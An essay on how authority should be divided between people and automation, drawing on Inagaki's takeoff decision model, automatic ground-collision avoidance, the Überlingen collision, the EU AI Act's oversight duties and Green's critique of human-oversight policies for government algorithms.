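Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, points out that operators have to adapt a system to situations its designers didn't anticipate. This is the best reason to let operators set the level of control. An operator who sets the level is also more likely to know what it is, and it is fairer to hold her responsible for the result.

Giving people a say can also improve their work. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003), 40 people did a simulated air traffic control task while watching a gauge. A computer estimated how busy they were from their performance on the gauge, then either suggested a change in automation or imposed it. While the automation was on, people did better if the computer had suggested the change rather than imposed it.

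The main objection to letting people set the level of automation is that they have to choose when they are least able to. Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, argued that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably manage with little or no aid. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) cites this argument and experiments by Harris and colleagues in which tired people were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in a simulated chemical plant, automation set by the user helped in normal running but lost its advantage when faults occurred.

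### The system

In adaptive automation, the system changes the level by itself. The table shows three kinds of trigger that Inagaki discusses, with made-up examples.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | An alarm sounds, and the computer takes over routine tasks | The same event overloads some people and not others |
| Performance | An operator starts to miss gauge readings, and the computer takes over the gauges | Performance has to fall before help arrives |
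| Bodily signals | Heart rate or pupil size suggests overload, and the computer takes over a task | Sensors may react to brief fluctuations, and some people object to constant monitoring |

A system could also use a model of the operator to predict overload, but such a model is hard to get right. If the trigger is too sensitive, control will pass back and forth so often that the switching disrupts the work.

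A more serious objection is that people may not know who is in control of what. Inagaki describes a 1994 test flight at Toulouse in which the pilots of an Airbus A330 reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure. At about the same moment, the autopilot switched into a mode for levelling off at a set altitude, and the pilots didn't notice. The autopilot had calculated the climb for two working engines, so it kept raising the nose to achieve a climb rate the aircraft could no longer reach. The pilots saw that something was wrong but couldn't work out what the autopilot was doing. By the time the captain disconnected it, he could no longer prevent a crash.

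In the first of two experiments in Montgomery (2001), *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, 17 students controlled water levels and watched a set of gauges, which a computer could take over. Overall results were best when the computer took over the gauges after performance fell and the student decided when to take them back. But students left the gauges to the computer much of the time. They also made more mode errors, such as responding to a gauge that the computer was already handling, when the computer did the switching. In the second experiment, the computer signalled that a change was due and the student made it, which reduced these errors. Such a signal keeps the person informed, but responding to it takes time and attention that the person may not have in an emergency.

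Returning control to a person is also risky. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues put 20 people in a simulated automated car and gave them trivia questions to answer until the car signaled them to take over. After taking the wheel, they needed 15 to 25 seconds to drive normally again. Some of the signals came only 5 or 10 seconds before the hazard.

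### When a second's hesitation matters

Inagaki argues that always giving a human the final say over automation, as many designers think we should, can make an accident more likely when there are only seconds to act. His main example is an engine failure during take-off.

An aircraft on the runway has a decision speed, called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop; above it, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to stop the aircraft. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can seem like an engine failure. At 70 metres per second, a pilot who hesitates for two seconds uses up 140 metres of runway.

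Inagaki used a probability model to compare the expected losses when the pilot decides and when the computer decides. Which loss is smaller can depend on speed, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a wrong decision counts as a loss of 100 at any speed. The computer decides at once but is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. The pilot is wrong in only 2 per cent but hesitates in another 10 per cent. Hesitation causes little loss at low speed, but as much as a wrong decision near V1, the takeoff decision speed. The computer's expected loss is therefore 5 at any speed, while the pilot's rises from a little over 2 at low speed to about 12 near V1.

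| Speed | Cost of hesitating | Expected loss if the pilot decides | Expected loss if the computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Closer to V1 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Almost at V1 | 100 | 12 | 5 |

Near V1, the computer should decide, even though it makes more wrong decisions than the pilot, because the pilot may hesitate. If she never hesitated, her expected loss would be 2 at every speed, and she should always decide. Inagaki's model also gives the pilot authority far below V1 and the computer authority just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation.

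In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer. Cockpits show "Engine failure", which the pilot has to interpret as "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. A clearer display could say "Go" or "Abort" instead.

The argument depends on how reliable the computer is in an emergency. If the computer is wrong in more than 12 per cent of cases, the pilot in the example should decide at every speed. A bird strike that confuses the pilot might also damage the sensors and push the computer's error rate above that figure. The argument also applies only where delay does harm. A radiologist can usually think about a scan for another minute with no consequence beyond the lost time.

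### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force lets a computer take control from a pilot when a fighter is about to hit the ground. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's position and path with a map of the terrain. According to India Strategic, the system first prompts the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it steers the aircraft out of danger and then returns control. Defence Blog adds that the pilot can override it.

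Hard turns can make pilots faint, leaving them unable to choose how much control to give the aircraft. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived after the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took control.

Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had 34 accidents in which an F-16 hit the ground while under control, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system, so they have an interest in its success. Crashes per flying hour before and after its introduction and a record of needless interventions would be better evidence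 than a count of saves. Still, there is little doubt that the system should fly the aircraft when it is diving and the pilot is unconscious.

The pilot is also unlikely to be confused for long about who is in control, because the system takes over briefly and for a single purpose. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, describes design rules under which the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Few other decisions suit this arrangement so well. A computer can calculate when an aircraft will hit a mountain, but it has no comparable way to detect that a loan officer is about to treat an applicant unfairly.

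### The person, in advance

People can also limit their later choices while they are calm, which is called pre-commitment. For example, the radiologist could look at last year's results in January and have the software hide the draft of every scarred lung until she records her own reading. She then can't skip the reading at the end of a long shift, with forty scans waiting. This protects her from tiredness and hurry, but if she was wrong in January about which scans the program handles badly, she will check the wrong ones all year. An update to the program in March could also make a good limit useless.

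Inagaki applies the same idea to automatic action. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali in Colombia received a warning that they were about to hit a mountain. They pulled up and applied full thrust, but didn't notice that the speed brakes were still out, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki thinks that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. He argues that automation may take such life-saving actions without an order if the operator approved them beforehand. The pilot would then exercise some authority over the decision before the flight.

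A fixed rule can also let other people predict what someone will do. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that instructs pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. When both aircraft have the system, it coordinates the instructions so that one climbs and the other descends. On 1 July 2002, two airliners approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew followed the system's instruction to descend. The other crew received an instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend. They followed the controller, and the aircraft collided.

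International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it. This makes sense even if controllers are usually right, because a controller may not know which instructions each crew has received from the system. A crew that disobeys the system, even for a sensible reason, also makes the system's instructions to the other aircraft dangerous. In the Überlingen collision, the crew that followed the system's instructions died because the other crew didn't follow theirs.

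Any such rule can fail in a case that its writers didn't foresee. The collision-avoidance system sometimes gives unnecessary advice, and in some situations following it could endanger the aircraft. The rule makes an exception for that danger, so the pilots still have to use their judgement, with about five seconds to respond. Letting them disobey whenever they felt sure would be risky, because people under stress can feel sure and be wrong. An exception is safer if it depends on something the crew can observe, such as a stall warning. But nobody can list every exception, and a rule written after one accident can do harm in a different emergency. The Air Force's wartime ban on launching Patriots without permission would probably have done harm if more ballistic missiles had arrived.

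### Required practice, rotation and law

Institutions can require things people seldom choose to do, such as practising without automation. A pilot loses almost nothing by postponing one practice session, so she may keep postponing it, but an airline can schedule it for her. A hospital can also take account of harm to patients that a hurried radiologist doesn't feel.

An employer could also rotate reviewers, so that nobody approves a system's work for too long. This would help if people grow careless during a session, but most testers in Anthropic's planted-command test missed the dangerous command even early on. Rotating reviewers often could also do harm, because a new reviewer needs time to learn where the system tends to fail.

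An institution could set a minimum amount of checking and let staff do more. But if a program is very accurate, extra checks can make the reports worse, so a hospital might need to set a maximum as well.

Governments can set requirements for many employers at once. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that makers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. This is the only psychological bias that the Act names. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary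 skills.

These duties don't apply yet. A regulation that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Systems that are part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. This later date would probably apply to a program that reads scans.

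Awareness alone may not achieve much. Skitka's students knew their aid could make mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the awareness duty falls on the maker, although automation bias arises partly from conditions the user's employer controls. For example, a maker can warn radiologists about overreliance, but the hospital decides how many scans they must read an hour. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving an overseer was biased often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

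### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

Green (2021) makes a broader objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular decision as it is made, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score and release a defendant before trial. He concludes that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask.

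Green also argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supervise it, and when it causes harm, the agency and the algorithm's maker can blame that person. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if the justification won approval. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms altogether or to let them decide alone.

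One reply is that people sometimes improve on a system, especially when they are better at the task than it is, as Vaccaro and colleagues found. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency with good evidence that oversight works could keep its overseers. He and a defender of human oversight might therefore agree about many systems but disagree about whether an agency should have to prove that oversight works before relying on it.

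Another reply is that even weak oversight can be worth having. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 harmful errors a year, and an overseer catches 20 without introducing new ones. The overseer helps, but whether the agency should use the algorithm also depends on how many harmful errors its officials would make alone. If they would make 150, reducing the total to 80 is a large improvement. If they would make 50, using the algorithm adds 30 errors a year, and the overseer's presence may have helped the agency justify using it. Green's objection is strongest in the second case, and an agency can't tell which case it is in unless it measures how well its officials do alone.

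The Act relies on technical standards to spell out what makers must do. To make the EU's requirement more demanding, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. A maker might then have to show that its design reduces overreliance, which would be closer to what Green wants than a warning in the manual.

### Who checks the institution?

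Institutions, like individuals, can drift into delegating more than they intended, as the US Army did with Patriot's automatic mode. A hospital that seldom hears about missed tumours may overrate its scan-reading program, and if it is paid per report, it gains when its radiologists skip their checks. It may also have to rely on the maker's accuracy figures because it no longer has enough staff who read scans unaided to run its own test.

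But institutions can collect evidence much faster than one person. A clinic with ten radiologists could collect the 15,000 error-free drafts from the earlier example in about eight weeks instead of more than a year. That count is useful only if the clinic would find out about any errors. The clinic can also assign the testing to someone who doesn't benefit from a good result.

That tester could also be wrong or biased, and so could a regulator who inspects the tester's work. But people don't need a final judge whom everyone can trust if the institution publishes results it can't easily influence, such as laboratory findings or the number of crashes. Outsiders can then compare those results with what the institution claimed.

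Laboratory experiments cannot settle whether a city's welfare officers should follow a chatbot's view of which families deserve help first. The kind of public review Green proposes would at least let those families object before the city starts using the chatbot. But the reviewers would start from the city's own written case, and they might approve it without checking it carefully. The city could reduce that risk by paying critics to write a second report and by having each approval expire after two years, so that the reviewers have to look again.
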